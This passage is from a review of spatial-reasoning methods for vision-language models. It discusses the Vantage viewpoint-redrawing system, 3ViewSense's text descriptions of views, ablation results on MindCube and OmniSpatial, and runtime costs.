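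The researchers separated the effect of the training from the effect of generating pictures at answer time. Averaged over MindCube's two harder parts, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.5% without training or generated pictures and 43.8% with the pictures alone. After training, it scored 48.8% without pictures and 53.3% with them. Training raised the score more than the pictures did, and it also seems to have made the model better at using them.

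### Redrawing only what the cameras saw

Vantage, a system that needs no extra training, avoids invented content by reusing only what is in the input pictures. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seek-and-View Reasoning for Multi-View Spatial Understanding*, describe how it works:

1. A reconstruction program turns the input pictures into a cloud of coloured 3D points and estimates where each camera stood. Simple rules put the relations between the cameras into words, such as "moved to the left and forward, and turned 95° right".
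2. The vision-language model picks the most relevant picture and works out which part of the scene the question is about.
3. It plans a new viewpoint by choosing one of 17 camera moves from that picture, such as panning right, orbiting the scene or rising to a bird's-eye view. It also writes notes on what to look for.
4. A program redraws the points from the new viewpoint, leaving blank any surface that no camera saw.
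5. The model answers using the original pictures, the new one, the notes and the camera relations.

The system makes only one camera move, so the new picture often can't show the observer's own view. If the observer is sitting on a sofa that faces the camera, no single move both puts the viewpoint on the sofa and turns it toward the camera's original position. Orbits stop at 90 degrees, and turning around doesn't change the viewpoint's position. The model could choose a bird's-eye view, but it would still have to work out the observer's left and right.

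Vantage raised the overall scores of all six models tested, by an average of 8.2 points over 5,496 questions. Its effect was less consistent on OmniSpatial's perspective-taking questions, which each come with one picture. Qwen3.6-27B rose from 52.6% to 68.6% and GPT-5.4 from 47.4% to 49.0%, while two 8-billion-parameter models lost 2 to 3 points. Qwen3.6-27B's result is impressive because, even if it got all 102 camera questions right, it must have answered about 62% of the others correctly, compared with about 55% for GPT-5.6 Terra on its own.

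Much of the gain on MindCube, however, came from the written camera relations.

| Model | Alone | With camera relations in words | Full Vantage | Vantage with a random camera move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 26.0% | 44.8% | 49.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.3% | 41.3% | 46.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.0% | 82.4% | 85.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.5% | 63.4% | 76.1% | 72.0% |

For the three Qwen models, the words alone produced more than two-thirds of the improvement, and a random camera move worked nearly as well as a planned one. Gemma benefited more from the rest of the system. Its score rose from 36% to 100% on questions from another test, BLINK, about how the camera moved between two pictures, but the camera relations practically contain the answers to those questions.

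OmniSpatial gives a cleaner test of the picture's effect because there is only one input image, and so no camera relations to describe. Gemma scored 51.7% alone, 55.4% with the new picture, 53.7% with the notes and 56.1% with both. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the scores were 41.9%, 43.1%, 43.0% and 44.7%. Out of 561 questions, adding only the picture gave Gemma about 21 more correct answers and Qwen3-VL-4B about 7. This is the most direct evidence that a synthesised picture helps with perspective-taking, though the effect is small. There is no such breakdown for Qwen3.6-27B, which improved much more.

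Chen and colleagues traced 1,200 of Vantage's wrong answers to the first step that went wrong, using 100 for each of four models on each of three tests with several pictures per question. In the smaller models, most failures came from misanalysing the question or planning the wrong view. Poor synthesis was rare and mostly involved reflections, transparent surfaces, heavy occlusion, or dark and blurry pictures. In other cases, the synthesized picture contained useful evidence, but the model ignored it or reasoned inconsistently.

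This method of counting makes synthesis look more reliable than it is, because a bad picture that follows a bad plan counts only as a planning failure. Blank areas are likely to cause more trouble in single-picture questions, because one photograph covers less of a room than several input pictures do.

Another experiment supports the finding that small models struggle with the early steps. When Qwen3.6-27B analysed the questions and planned the views, Qwen3-VL-4B's MindCube score rose from 49.0% to 64.9%. The larger model's written notes probably helped more than its choice of viewpoint, since its analysis alone raised the score to 56.9% and random moves had lowered the small model's score only slightly.

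### Front, left and top views in words

Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *3ViewSense*, use the front, left and top views of engineering drawings, but their model describes the views in text instead of drawing them. For a group of objects, it lists those visible from the front in order from left to right, and those visible from the left in order from back to front. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B to write these descriptions and then to reason from them, and finished with reinforcement learning.

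On photorealistic scenes unlike those in training, the model's score for locating one object relative to another rose from 46.7% to 76.1%. Its MindCube score rose from 27.2% to 38.9%. Neither result is much evidence of whether the model can answer from another observer's position. Even the list for the left view uses the original camera's back and front, so the model gets no practice with another observer's left and right. The researchers also used only the camera-viewpoint questions from OmniSpatial and ViewSpatial-Bench, on which the model gained 4.7 and 1.6 points.

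As a control, Zhan and colleagues trained a model on the same questions with only the answers. It did better than the view-based version on their own test (80.3% compared with 70.3%, both before reinforcement learning) but scored just 7.2% on ViewSpatial-Bench, where the view-based version scored 34.1%. They conclude that reasoning through views transfers better to new tests. But 7.2% is far below chance, which suggests that the answer-only model had stopped answering in the required format. The view-based version also scored slightly below the untrained model's 35.5%, so the comparison provides little evidence that the views helped.

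### The cost of a picture

Generating a picture for each question can be slow. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, ViewCrafter took 261 seconds per question and the method that built 3D models took 336, while the method that used cubes took 17. Qwen3-VL-8B needed 8 to 13 seconds to reason about a question without SpatialASM's generator, which added 38 to 58 seconds.

Redrawing existing points is much faster. Vantage took 5.7 seconds per question with Qwen3-VL-4B, while two other systems that use 3D tools, pySpatial and Think3D, took 18.1 and 20.4. These times come from a more powerful graphics processor than those Lee and colleagues used, so they are not directly comparable with theirs.

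Models that learn from pictures but answer without generating any avoid the time that generation takes. SpatialASM-8B took 7 seconds per question on one part of MindCube, about the same as the untrained model. On the other part, it took 19 seconds, compared with 13 for the untrained model. 3ViewSense shortened the model's answers to ViewSpatial-Bench questions from an average of 952 tokens to about 270.
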